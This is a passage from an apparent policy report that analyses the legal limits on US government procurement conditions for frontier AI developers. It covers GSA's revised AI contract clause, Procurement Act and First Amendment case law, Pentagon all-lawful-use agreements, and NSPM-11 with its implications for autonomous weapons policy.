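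The flow-down rules for subcontractors changed even more. In June GSA sorted suppliers into developers, operators, integrators and service providers, and wrote a companion clause for each. The issued clause instead applies to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. Bruce Andrews of Nvidia had urged this approach over the summer, writing that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," FedScoop reported. The issued clause still mentions the four roles but no longer defines them, and Mondaq found it unclear whether new companion clauses would follow.

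The flow-down may not apply at all to a frontier developer that sells through a cloud provider if the provider runs the model on its own servers and the developer never receives the agency's data. The prime contractor is still responsible for carrying out the clause and must use best efforts to vet its AI subcontractors. It can rely on their attestations and existing audit reports to do this.

The same principle eases a problem with open models. Because anyone can download them, the developer may have no contract with the company that builds a federal product on one, and so no agreement to the flow-down terms. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' trade association, called these obligations unworkable for open-weight developers (PSC 2026). Under the issued clause, a developer that only publishes weights and never handles government data seems to have no flow-down duties.

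GSA separately exempted open-source components and "fully open" models from flow-down of the rules on foreign origin and control. A model is fully open if its developer publishes the architecture, weights, code and data. Many of the best-known open models don't qualify because their developers publish the weights but not the training data.

### The liability cap

If an agency terminates an order for cause, the vendor's liability for decommissioning costs cannot exceed 25% of that order's value. On a $40 million order, the cap is $10 million, so if decommissioning the model cost $16 million, the vendor would owe $10 million and the agency would bear the other $6 million.

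Because the cap depends on the price, it gives agencies little protection when they buy at a steep discount. At Grok's price of $0.42 per agency, the cap would be about 10 cents. An agency that built its daily work around such a model would pay almost all the cost of removing it. The cap applies only to decommissioning costs, so it presumably does not limit liability under the False Claims Act.

### What remains of the ban on refusals

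GSA probably dropped the ban on refusals. It was part of the March licence paragraph, and by June GSA had pulled back from the broad licence, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Legal 500, MeriTalk and FedScoop describe the issued clause in some detail, and none mentions the ban. All three are secondary accounts, though, and the ban could survive in a few words of the licence.

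Usage policies are still vulnerable in another way, because the clause overrides a vendor's commercial agreements where they conflict with it, and a usage policy is normally part of those agreements. If an agency wants to use a model for a purpose the policy forbids, and nothing in the contract entitles it to that use, there is no conflict and the policy presumably stands. But if the licence or the order grants the use, the agency has a strong argument that the clause overrides the policy. An agency could therefore still negotiate an all-lawful-use term, but it would not get one automatically by buying through GSA.

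An agency can also suspend a model for refusing requests. A developer that makes its model more cautious might have to report the change if officials regard the extra refusals as degraded performance.

### Who objected

Vendors objected mostly on practical grounds. Responding to the March draft, the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), whose members sell commercial products to the government, warned GSA that unnecessary burdens "can drive companies out of the Government marketplace". It questioned the clause's scope, GSA's definitions and the contractor's responsibility for other companies' AI.

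The June draft addressed some of these complaints. PSC welcomed the narrower licence and the protection for contractors' intellectual property, but it asked for a clearer scope and a phased start. BSA, the software industry's trade association, objected that GSA's definition of a language-model system included "retrieval mechanisms" and "knowledge bases". An ordinary search engine could fall under the clause just because a chatbot used its results. Palantir called on GSA to withdraw the rule.

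GSA held a listening session on 14 July for companies, trade associations, academics and individual practitioners. Officials asked for specific changes that would protect the public's data and still let agencies adopt AI quickly, according to Alston & Bird. At the session, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar at George Washington University, proposed a three-part test for deciding which usage information to protect. The definition of "government usage context" closely resembles her test.

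Civil-liberties groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Upturn and the Center for Democracy & Technology jointly criticised the unbiased AI principles. FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* reported that the revised clause only partly satisfied them. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation said she was unsure exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant, and worried that officials could use the phrase to reject vendors whose models gave answers they disliked. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought the accuracy duty still left officials some room to pressure vendors, though less than before. He welcomed the power to suspend a model at any time because AI tools can behave unexpectedly.

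The principles remain in force even though the clause no longer contains them. Vendors must still supply related documents and testing methods on request, and agencies that order through GSA remain subject to M-26-04. An agency may therefore have to add neutrality terms to its own order.

A GSA spokesperson defended the changes, telling FedScoop that the agency was reducing duplicate compliance work, clarifying definitions and obligations, and improving "commercial workability". GSA's June notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), said the agency was seeking comments before acting because the subject is complex.

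### Who had the bargaining power

GSA conceded the most on terms that would have required vendors to change their products, suppliers or policies. The clearest example is the prohibition on foreign components. Read literally, it might have excluded every frontier model, because developers commonly use open-source software with contributors abroad. GSA could not enforce a rule that left it with no models to buy, so vendors had leverage on this term whether or not any of them threatened to withdraw.

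GSA kept the demands that vendors could meet without too much burden. It kept the ban on training with government data, its testing rights and the clause's priority over commercial terms, even though vendors had complained about that priority since March. It also expanded its power to suspend a model. A large customer can evidently insist on rules for its own data and its own use of a product, but GSA had much less success in dictating how vendors build the product or what they allow it to do.

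The drafts are weaker evidence about why GSA changed its mind. It received more than 75 comments over the summer and said it did not expect to publish a line-by-line account of the changes. Vendors, academics and civil-liberties groups all criticised the unbiased AI principles, so vendors cannot take sole credit for that change. GSA may also have asked for more in March than it expected to get, in which case it conceded less than it appears to have. GSA's memo dates its approval of the AI section to July, according to ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026), which relies on Nextgov/FCW. If that is right, GSA approved some version before the comment period closed on 3 August.

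It is also unclear how much the frontier developers influenced the clause. FedScoop's reports on the issued clause name Nvidia and Palantir as critics but attribute no demand to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. These five developers may have worked through trade associations, negotiated privately or had fewer objections.

Vendors can still push for changes to the clause. The class deviation has been in effect since 19 October and will remain GSA's policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, which would include another round of public comment. GSA had set no dates for the rulemaking when it issued the clause. In the meantime, it plans to update its schedule contracts through mass modifications, and contracting officers may add the clause to other existing contracts at their discretion.

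## How far does the law let the government go as a customer?

GSA dropped most of its March demands without a court ruling on them. If a developer sued over a condition, a court would ask whether Congress had authorized the executive branch to impose it, whether it conflicted with another statute, and whether it violated the Constitution, most likely the First Amendment. The government starts from a strong position. In *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that the government may choose its suppliers and set the terms on which it buys.

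### The link to economy and efficiency

The D.C. Circuit's *AFL-CIO v. Kahn* (1979) is the leading case on how far the President can go in pursuing the Procurement Act's aims of economy and efficiency.

In 1978 President Carter tried to slow inflation by announcing voluntary standards for the whole economy. They limited annual pay rises to 7% and asked companies to raise prices more slowly than they recently had. His administration then required companies with federal contracts above $5 million to certify that they complied. A company that broke the standards could lose its contract and become ineligible for others. Officials expected the programme to cover 65% to 70% of federal procurement spending, or about $50 billion.

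Labour unions sued, and the court sided with Carter by six votes to three. Judge Skelly Wright wrote that the ruling was not a "blank check" and that an order under the Act needs a "sufficiently close nexus" to economy and efficiency, which include price, quality, suitability and availability. He reasoned that companies that held down their prices would charge the government less in negotiated contracts. If most companies complied, the government would pay less overall, and lower inflation would reduce its future costs. An agency might occasionally have to reject the lowest bidder, but the President could reasonably conclude that the savings would exceed the extra cost.

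Carter's condition was entity-wide, covering a company's pay and prices in general, so *Kahn* is the best precedent for a President who wants to influence everything a developer does. But it is easy to see how lower prices save a buyer money. The government would have more trouble showing that it saves money when a developer changes how it tests a model that no agency uses.

Later decisions made the test easier to pass. In *UAW-Labor Employment and Training Corp. v. Chao* (2003), the D.C. Circuit upheld an order requiring contractors to post notices about employees' rights not to pay for some union activities, even though the connection between such notices and efficient purchasing is weak. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Impose Requirements on Federal Contractors* concludes that even an "attenuated link" may be enough.

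### Conflict with another statute

An order that promotes efficiency is still unlawful if it contradicts another act of Congress. In March 1995 President Clinton barred agencies from contracting with employers that permanently replaced lawfully striking workers. He argued that replacing strikers made employers worse suppliers because it prolonged disputes and deprived them of their most experienced staff. The order applied to contracts above $100,000. Federal contractors and subcontractors then employed about 26 million people, or 22% of the workforce.

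In *Chamber of Commerce of U.S. v. Reich* (1996), the D.C. Circuit struck down President Clinton's order to stop federal contractors from permanently replacing strikers. The court found that the order conflicted with the National Labor Relations Act, the main federal law on unions and strikes, which lets employers hire permanent replacements during a strike over pay or conditions. A 1993 bill to remove this right had failed in Congress, and Clinton could not use contracts to take away a right that the statute still gave employers.

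*Reich* would help developers less than it helped the employers, because no federal statute appears to give developers a comparable right to train or release models as they choose. A new federal AI law could change this. If it made testing voluntary, for instance, a developer could argue that a contract condition requiring tests contradicted Congress's choice.

### The split over vaccines and wages

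President Biden used the Procurement Act to require contractors' employees to be vaccinated against COVID-19 and, in Executive Order 14026, to require a $15 minimum wage for workers on federal contracts. Federal appeals courts disagreed in the resulting lawsuits, and their rulings bind only the lower courts in their own regions.

The Ninth Circuit, in *Mayes v. Biden*, was the only appeals court to uphold the vaccine requirement, according to Notice & Comment, an administrative law blog. Judges elsewhere relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive branch needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of vast economic or political significance. They doubted that a statute about efficient purchasing gave the President power over the health choices of millions of workers.

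The wage order had a closer connection to purchasing, but the courts still disagreed about whether it was lawful. The Ninth Circuit majority in *State of Nebraska v. Su* (2024) held that Biden had exceeded his authority. It read the Act's economy and efficiency language as a statement of purpose that gives the President no power by itself (Dorsey, 2024). Three Fifth Circuit judges in *State of Texas v. Trump* (2025) accepted Biden's argument that the government benefits from contractors that pay their workers adequately (600 Camp, *Minimum Wage, On Stage*, 2025).

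President Trump revoked the wage order on 14 March 2025, and the Labor Department stopped enforcing it, according to Inside Government Contracts. Two weeks later the Fifth Circuit withdrew its ruling (Spezzamonte, 2025, *5th Circ. Nixes Fed Contractor Wage Decision After Trump EO*).

| Ruling | Order | Who won | Value as precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ninth Circuit, *Mayes v. Biden* | Vaccines | President | Persuasive only; the court vacated it as moot |
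| Tenth Circuit, *Bradford* (2024) | $15 wage | President | Appears to stand |
| Ninth Circuit, *Nebraska v. Su* (2024) | $15 wage | Challengers | Less certain since Trump revoked the order |
| Fifth Circuit, *Texas v. Trump* (2025) | $15 wage | President | None that binds; the court vacated it as moot |

The Supreme Court has not settled the split, partly because when a new President revokes an order, the lawsuits about it often end before the justices can decide them. A developer's chances therefore depend partly on where it sues. A court in Washington, D.C., would apply *Kahn*. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, so they could sue there and cite *Su*.

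*Su* contains a second argument that could help developers. The majority held that the Labor Department's rule carrying out the wage order had to meet the ordinary standards for agency rules. Otherwise, the judges said, agencies could avoid public accountability "by simply issuing an executive order first" (quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Biden's $15 Federal Contractor Wage Rule Nixed by Ninth Cir*). The majority also held that the department had failed to consider any alternative to $15. An AI clause could fail for the same reason even if the President had the power to order it.

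### Buying and regulating

Courts have also asked whether a government is acting as a buyer or using its purchases to regulate. The two main cases involve states and concern preemption, the rule that federal law displaces conflicting state law, so neither directly limits a federal agency.

In *Wisconsin Department of Industry v. Gould* (1986), the Supreme Court rejected Wisconsin's argument that it was only choosing its suppliers when it refused to buy from companies that had broken federal labour law three times in five years. The Court disagreed because the policy punished companies for past violations whether or not these affected anything they sold to Wisconsin. The state was adding its own penalty to those already in federal law.

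The Court reached the opposite result in *Boston Harbor* (1993). A Massachusetts agency was paying to clean up the harbour and made its contractors accept a labour agreement that included a promise not to strike. A private owner of a large construction project might well have wanted the same promise, and the requirement covered only that project. The agency was acting as a buyer, so federal labour law did not displace the requirement.

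The D.C. Circuit has applied this distinction to federal contracts. In *Reich*, it treated Clinton's order as regulation because the order was meant to change the behaviour of thousands of companies. In *Chao*, the government argued for a more lenient approach because companies could choose to do business elsewhere. The court rejected that argument, but qualified its rejection with "at least in labor law". No court is bound to apply the distinction to AI, but a judge deciding whether a condition is related closely enough to efficient purchasing would probably ask similar questions, such as whether a private customer would want the term and whether it covers anything beyond the product.

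### Speech outside the contract

Under the unconstitutional conditions doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a constitutional right, even if it didn't have to offer the benefit. Most of the cases that matter to AI developers concern speech.

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a government may not end a contract to punish a contractor for speaking on matters of public concern, unless its interests as a contracting party outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Keen Umbehr hauled rubbish for a Kansas county, whose commissioners ended his contract after he publicly criticised them. The county could also win by proving that it would have ended the contract anyway. The Court left open whether a bidder with no existing relationship with the government has the same protection.

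In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools challenged a statute that withheld federal funds from universities giving military recruiters less access than other employers. If one part of a university refused, the whole university could lose money. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the statute. Congress could have ordered universities to give recruiters this access, so it could also make the access a condition of funding. The statute regulated what the schools did, and they remained free to criticise the military.

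The government lost *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2013). Congress had required organisations to adopt a policy opposing prostitution if they received certain funds for fighting HIV and AIDS. The Court said Congress could choose which activities to fund, but could not use the money to control what the organisations said outside the programme.

These cases give the government more freedom to impose entity-wide conditions on conduct than on speech. If Congress could constitutionally order every developer to test its models, the First Amendment would not prevent the government from requiring tests in a contract. The President would still need statutory authority to add the requirement. It is unclear how far training or publishing a model counts as speech.

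The unbiased AI principles are probably lawful as long as agencies apply them only to the models they buy. An agency can decide what its own chatbot should be like. It would have a much weaker legal case if it rejected a neutral federal product because it disliked the answers the developer's public chatbot gave other people.

### Certification backed by the False Claims Act

Executive Order 14173 of January 2025 has become the main recent test of these rules. It requires every federal contract and grant to include two terms. The recipient must agree that its compliance with federal anti-discrimination law is material to payment under the False Claims Act, and must certify that it does not operate "any programs promoting DEI" that violate federal anti-discrimination law. The certification covers the whole organisation, including programmes that receive no federal money.

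Baltimore and two academic associations sued, and in February 2025 Judge Adam Abelson blocked the certification. The Fourth Circuit reversed him on 6 February 2026 in *National Association of Diversity Officers in Higher Education v. Trump*. The judges agreed that the certification harmed the plaintiffs, who had to choose between changing their programmes, signing and risking a false certification, or giving up federal money. But the plaintiffs had brought a facial challenge, which attacks a rule as a whole rather than one use of it, and which courts rarely accept. The certification required compliance only with laws that already applied, which nobody has a First Amendment right to break. If officials misread those laws, an organisation could challenge the interpretation when the government tried to enforce it. The certification's application to unfunded programmes gave the judges "some pause,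 but not enough" to block it.

A federal court in Chicago had reached the opposite conclusion in April 2025. Judge Matthew Kennelly found that a nonprofit that helps women enter the skilled trades was likely to win its First Amendment claim, and he barred the Labor Department from enforcing the certification. In October 2025 he refused to limit the order to that one organisation, even though the Supreme Court had recently warned judges against protecting people who had not sued (*Memorandum Opinion* (2025)). The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on 30 January 2026, and its judges seemed concerned about how broad his order was, according to the National Law Review. The court appears not to have ruled by early December.

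Trump issued a stricter requirement in March 2026. Executive Order 14398 requires contractors to promise not to engage in "racially discriminatory DEI activities", which it defines as treating people differently because of race or ethnicity. They must also give agencies access to their records and report subcontractors that may have broken the clause (Mondaq, *Federal Contractors Face Escalating Enforcement With New Executive Order Targeting Racial Discrimination*). In *NADOHE et al v. Trump* (2026), the challengers argued that the order punishes lawful speech about race.

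Abelson heard that case too, and on 14 October he declined to block the order. He read the clause as covering only work under the contract and only intentional discrimination, which federal law already prohibits. He wrote that enforcement over speech outside the contract "may well be unconstitutional retaliation" (quoted in the National Law Review's *Court Refuses to Block Executive Order Barring 'Racially Discriminatory DEI Activities'*). Nineteen states and the District of Columbia have a separate lawsuit pending over how agencies carried out the order. On 25 November, Fritzinger, Leonard and Prosen (2026) wrote that the administration had avoided further judicial scrutiny "for the moment" (*Contractor FCA Risk After DEI Order Survives Court Challenge*).

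The government could attach the same kind of certification to AI safety. A developer that knowingly signed a false one would risk triple damages, and that risk might change its behaviour long before anyone sued. But the government won these rulings largely because the certifications repeated existing law. Federal law imposes few duties on how developers train or test frontier models, so an AI safety certification would usually create a new duty, and the government could not rely on the same defence.

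### Four invented conditions

The law almost certainly lets an agency that buys access to a model require the developer to protect the model's weights from theft, with limits on staff access and regular outside audits. An agency that relies on a model has an ordinary customer's interest in stopping an attacker from stealing it and searching it for weaknesses, and a bank might ask for the same protection.

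The law on requiring a developer to secure its model weights as a condition of a federal contract is close to settled. The developer's best argument against the condition is that it reaches beyond government work, because the developer probably serves the same weights to all its customers and would have to secure them for everyone. A court would be unlikely to reject the condition for that reason, but under the reasoning in *Su* it might set aside a government-wide rule if the agency had ignored cheaper ways to protect the model. Congress could write a security standard into statute, as it did for Chinese telecommunications equipment in Section 889, or forbid agencies to demand one.

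It is much harder to predict whether courts would uphold an executive order that let a developer hold federal contracts only if it tested every new model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it to anyone. The government would rely on *Kahn*, in which the court upheld a condition on a company's whole business. It could also argue that agencies will probably buy some of these models later, and that a developer whose public model causes a disaster may be unable to keep supplying the government.

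The developer would answer that the order covers models no agency has asked for and may never buy. Private customers rarely demand control over products sold to other people, so the order looks like regulation. The developer could also invoke the major questions doctrine, since a handful of companies make the most capable models and the order might in effect set national policy on releasing them.

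The government would have a reasonable chance of winning in the D.C. Circuit and a worse one in the Ninth. It could improve its chances by limiting the tests to models it plans to buy and close variants of them. Congress could largely settle the question of authority by approving the condition in a statute or by requiring the tests of all developers. Congress could also cancel the order. A member of Congress introduced a bill to nullify Clinton's order on strikers the day he issued it, according to the House Committee on Economic and Educational Opportunities' *House Report 104-163*.

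A contract term that barred a developer's executives from criticising the administration's AI policy would almost certainly fail in court, because it would control speech outside the contract, which the Supreme Court did not allow in *Alliance for Open Society*. Ending an existing contract over such criticism would raise the retaliation problem in *Umbehr*. A federal district judge in Washington, D.C. also held in *Jenner & Block LLP v. U.S. Department of Justice* that an executive order against a law firm violated the First Amendment.

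The government could best defend a narrower rule. An agency can protect confidential information, stop a contractor from claiming to speak for it, and decide what its own chatbot says. The government might also argue that public attacks had made it impossible to work with the company, but it would need evidence of actual disruption. Congress could not make the broad ban lawful by enacting it, because the First Amendment binds Congress too, and the condition in *Alliance for Open Society* was in a statute.

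This law is the most settled of the four, but a developer may struggle to prove why it lost a contract. Officials seldom write a ban on criticism into a contract, and they can give a reason other than criticism when they end one. *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), the lawsuit over the government's order that agencies stop using Anthropic's products, shows how much can depend on the official record. A new bidder would have even less certainty, because *Umbehr* did not decide whether new bidders are protected.

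The fourth condition is a pause on training. Suppose the President barred agencies from buying from any developer that trained a model above a set size during the next year. The government could argue that a pause would give developers time to fix security and control problems that might disrupt the services agencies depend on. It could also point out that a developer is free to decline federal contracts and keep training.

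The developer could reply that the pause would make federal purchasing worse, because agencies would wait longer for better models and might lose suppliers that preferred not to pause. In *Kahn*, the government could at least explain how the condition would lower its costs. The most obvious effect of a pause is to reduce the quality of what the government can buy, and the main benefit, if any, goes to the public rather than to the government as a customer. Even in the D.C. Circuit, a court would probably conclude that the President needed a clearer statute.

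No court appears to have ruled on anything close to a training pause, so that prediction rests on analogy. An agency could lawfully require a developer to leave the model it bought unchanged for the length of the contract, since customers often want a stable version. Congress could go much further and use its power to regulate interstate commerce to order all developers to pause training. A developer might still bring a First Amendment challenge, but it could no longer argue that the President had used a purchasing law to regulate AI.

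## What do defence contracts ask of frontier developers?

The government's legal position is strongest when it sets terms for a product it buys. The Department of Defense has used that position to get several frontier developers to accept a term allowing all lawful uses, although GSA retreated from a similar term for civilian purchases. The department negotiated separate agreements, and most of their text is unpublished.

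### The agreements of 2025 and 2026

In mid-2025 the department announced agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Anthropic and OpenAI signed prototype other transaction agreements instead of FAR contracts.

The $200 million was a ceiling. The department legally committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI at signing, about 1% of the maximum, according to its June 2025 contract announcement. It could commit more as it ordered more work, but it had no duty to spend the rest, so the ceiling is a poor guide to what any of the four companies earned.

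The department then reached agreements in May 2026 with eight companies to deploy their technology on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* on national security AI. The department named Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Oracle, Reflection AI and SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI. Several of these mainly sell cloud computing or chips, so the eight are not all frontier developers. Anthropic, which had refused the department's terms, was not among them. The announcement described the purpose as lawful operational use but did not include the contracts or their prices.

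### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

OpenAI has published more of its terms than the other two. At the end of February 2026 it released excerpts from its agreement for classified work, which lets the department use its system "for all lawful purposes". The system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Any handling of Americans' private information must comply with the Fourth Amendment and existing surveillance law. After critics called this too weak, OpenAI announced an additional term barring intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers.

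OpenAI described stronger safeguards than the excerpts contain. It listed three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also said it would provide the model only through the cloud, run its own safety filters, and keep security-cleared staff involved. The excerpts concern permitted uses, so they don't show how firmly the contract secures those arrangements.

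The difference matters most for weapons. As OpenAI describes it, its red line has no exceptions, but the published clause applies only where another rule requires human control. If the department's policy allows an autonomous weapon, the clause appears to allow it too. OpenAI said the agreement locks in the standards that applied when it signed, which would protect it if the department later loosened them. The excerpts cite the January 2023 version of the department's weapons directive when they discuss testing, but the prohibition itself refers to department policy without a date.

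Google and xAI appear to have published no comparable contract language, so evidence of their terms comes from press reports. The Information reported in April 2026 that Google had agreed to allow use for any lawful government purpose. The agreement reportedly says the system is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But it reportedly gives Google no veto over lawful operations and requires the company to help adjust its safety filters at the government's request. If the report is accurate, Google has no means of enforcing the stated intent. Axios reported in February that xAI had accepted the all-lawful-use standard for classified systems, apparently without negotiating exceptions.

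### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026 President Trump adopted much of the department's position as policy for every national security agency. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the military, the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses national security systems. These agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company is able to prevent the use of an AI system that personnel depend on for their missions, or to disable, degrade or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

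The wording may not allow a company to switch a system off even with approval, because the words about approval could apply only to modifications. The fact sheet applies them to disabling and degrading as well, as does Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. That reading is more sensible, since the government would be unlikely to forbid a shutdown it had agreed to.

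Removing a developer's capability to cut off access takes more than a contract term, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can cut off access whatever the contract provides. An agency would have to run the model on computers the developer doesn't control, or keep a copy it could start up if the service stopped. Either would create another place from which someone could steal the weights. A contractual ban backed by penalties would be simpler, but the developer would still be able to cut off access. Similarly, a company that runs the safety filters OpenAI describes can tighten them to block some uses.

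NSPM-11 also directs agency heads to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) describes the targets as companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. This description goes a little beyond the memorandum, which never mentions usage policies. A developer that openly negotiates a limit before signing has not disabled anything. But the memorandum doesn't define a pattern or set a minimum number of incidents, so agency heads will decide what counts.

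If an older contract has no clause against disabling the system, the agency would normally have to terminate for convenience, or use whatever exit an other transaction agreement provides. NSPM-11 creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer would have to challenge a termination under the contract, procurement law or the Constitution.

The termination rule also covers contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. If an integrator sells the army a planning tool built on a disfavoured developer's model, the army might have to end that contract. The integrator therefore has a strong reason to replace the model first, and the developer could lose business from customers that never objected to its policies.

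An agency head can waive the rule for up to a year where national security requires it, for example to meet an operational need, test a model or share threat intelligence. The agency head must report each waiver in writing to two of the President's advisers within 30 days. The text doesn't prohibit a second waiver when the first expires.

The waivers are a sign that the government expects to need some developers it would rather drop. As a longer-term answer, Trump gave agencies 120 days to update their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models "from multiple vendors". An agency with three suitable models can credibly threaten to drop one, which gives it much more leverage than it would have if only one developer's model could do the job. Michael Horowitz, a former defence official who wrote the other half of the commentary with Nguyen, asked how the United States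 would benefit from losing the talent and technology of one of the leading AI companies.

### What agencies had to produce

NSPM-11 set a series of deadlines, and several of the resulting documents could add to what defence contracts require.

| Due in 2026 | Document or task | Possible effect on developers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Changes which military uses department policy allows |
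| 3 September | Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Could lead to testing and reporting duties |
| 3 September | Classified annex | Not public |
| 3 September | Roadmap for computing, including an AI test range | Lets agencies test models in military conditions |
| 3 October | Faster purchasing from several vendors | More competition for each contract |
| 3 October | Baseline security practices and standard test methods | Could become contract terms |

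As of early December 2026, none of these documents appears to be public. For most of them, that is weak evidence of delay, because the annex is classified, agencies can change purchasing procedures internally, and the test methods go to the White House for review before publication "where appropriate".

It is better evidence for the weapons directive, because the department published the earlier versions. The revision was still pending in late July, when *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) discussed what it should change. Meanwhile, the department is setting up a new Autonomous Warfare Command for drones and robots. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported that officials plan to nominate its commander by 7 January and have it operating at a basic level by 1 October 2027.

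The department did issue narrower rules in September, in an instruction on software development. AI coding services must guarantee by contract that they won't share government data and prompts or use them to train outside models. They must also let officials audit and monitor their use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. These terms resemble GSA's data rules, and MeriTalk does not link them to NSPM-11.

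### The directive on autonomous weapons

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) reports that the department updated the directive in January 2023 but left its core unchanged.

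The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires testing and evaluation, and people must be able to intervene if a weapon starts to behave in unintended ways. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, which doesn't necessarily mean that a person approves every shot. Senior officials review certain weapons before the department develops and fields them, although the department can waive that review. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the department to limit the waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also objected that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has been active in armed drone operations.

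These are instructions to the department, but OpenAI's contract makes them limits on how the department may use the company's model. The contract's undated wording suggests that its prohibition follows current policy, in which case Hegseth could loosen it by revising the directive, without asking OpenAI. OpenAI says the contract preserves the 2023 standards, and if that is right, revising the directive would not loosen the prohibition.

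The directive also fits frontier models awkwardly. A language model that ranks possible targets for an officer does not itself select and engage them, so it may fall outside the definition even if the officer nearly always follows its ranking. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring far more of what frontier developers sell under the directive's testing rules.

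Military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. In April the Joint Staff revised its targeting principles to envision "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The revised document also warns that relying exclusively on AI poses serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The two accounts can both be true, because the revision describes future warfare and the official described current practice.

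Some members of Congress want firmer limits. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Democratic senator Gallego (2026) warned that a rapid revision could put US troops and allies at risk if it shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host US forces (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). A Senate panel has also approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, judging by the title of the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

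### More testing, fewer restrictions

The department can use its contracts to make a model safer. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines each term. A robust system, for instance, maintains its performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended operating conditions. A developer that wanted defence work might have to study how its model fails when communications are poor or an enemy feeds it false information, and some of the improvements could reach its other customers. However, the memorandum sets no passing thresholds, so how demanding these requirements are depends largely on the unpublished test methods.

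The department can also use the same contracts to require a developer to drop its own restrictions. Under an all-lawful-use term, the remaining limits come from law and from policies that the executive branch can often change by itself. NSPM-11 immediately changed some of those policies by rescinding President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, whose accompanying framework prohibited certain uses of AI and set minimum risk-management practices for others. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objected that Trump had put no comparable framework in its place. The governance policy due in September could restore part of the old framework, because NSPM-11 calls for it to be consistent with OMB's civilian rules where appropriate.

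Other readers found the memorandum more restrained. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) treats its testing requirements and its ban on unlawful surveillance as a turn towards caution after the administration's earlier hands-off approach. Horowitz sees more continuity with Biden's policy than change. EPIC is more convincing on enforceable limits, since a ban on unlawful surveillance prohibits only what is already illegal.

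The government's argument for all-lawful-use terms rests on the chain of command. Voters elect the President, who directs the military through civilian and military leaders, and commanders answer for how their forces use AI. AI company executives are outside this chain. If their usage policy forbids something the law allows, they in effect overrule officials who are accountable to the public, and they could do so when troops are already relying on the system. Horowitz writes that experts from both parties have long argued for keeping humans in the military responsible for AI. But he says such a framework works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks, and he doubts that many people trust this White House to do so.

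Developers base their arguments for restrictions on what they know about their models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in February 2026 that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. The law may allow a strike on an enemy vehicle, but that doesn't show that a model can tell the vehicle from an ambulance. The developer has usually tested the model more than anyone else and knows more about how it fails. A customer that can override the developer's restrictions may override some that exist because the model is bad at the task.

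Amodei objected to domestic surveillance for a different reason. He argued that the law had not caught up with AI, because agencies can buy data about Americans' movements and associations without a warrant, and a model can assemble it into a detailed picture of someone's life. A more reliable model would make this problem worse. The government can fairly reply that Congress should close these legal gaps, and that a contract with one vendor is a poor way to do it. Nguyen, who also wants Congress to set the limits, notes that NSPM-11 leaves open whether the developer, the executive branch, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful. Until that is settled, government lawyers will usually decide first, often about classified uses that no court will hear about.

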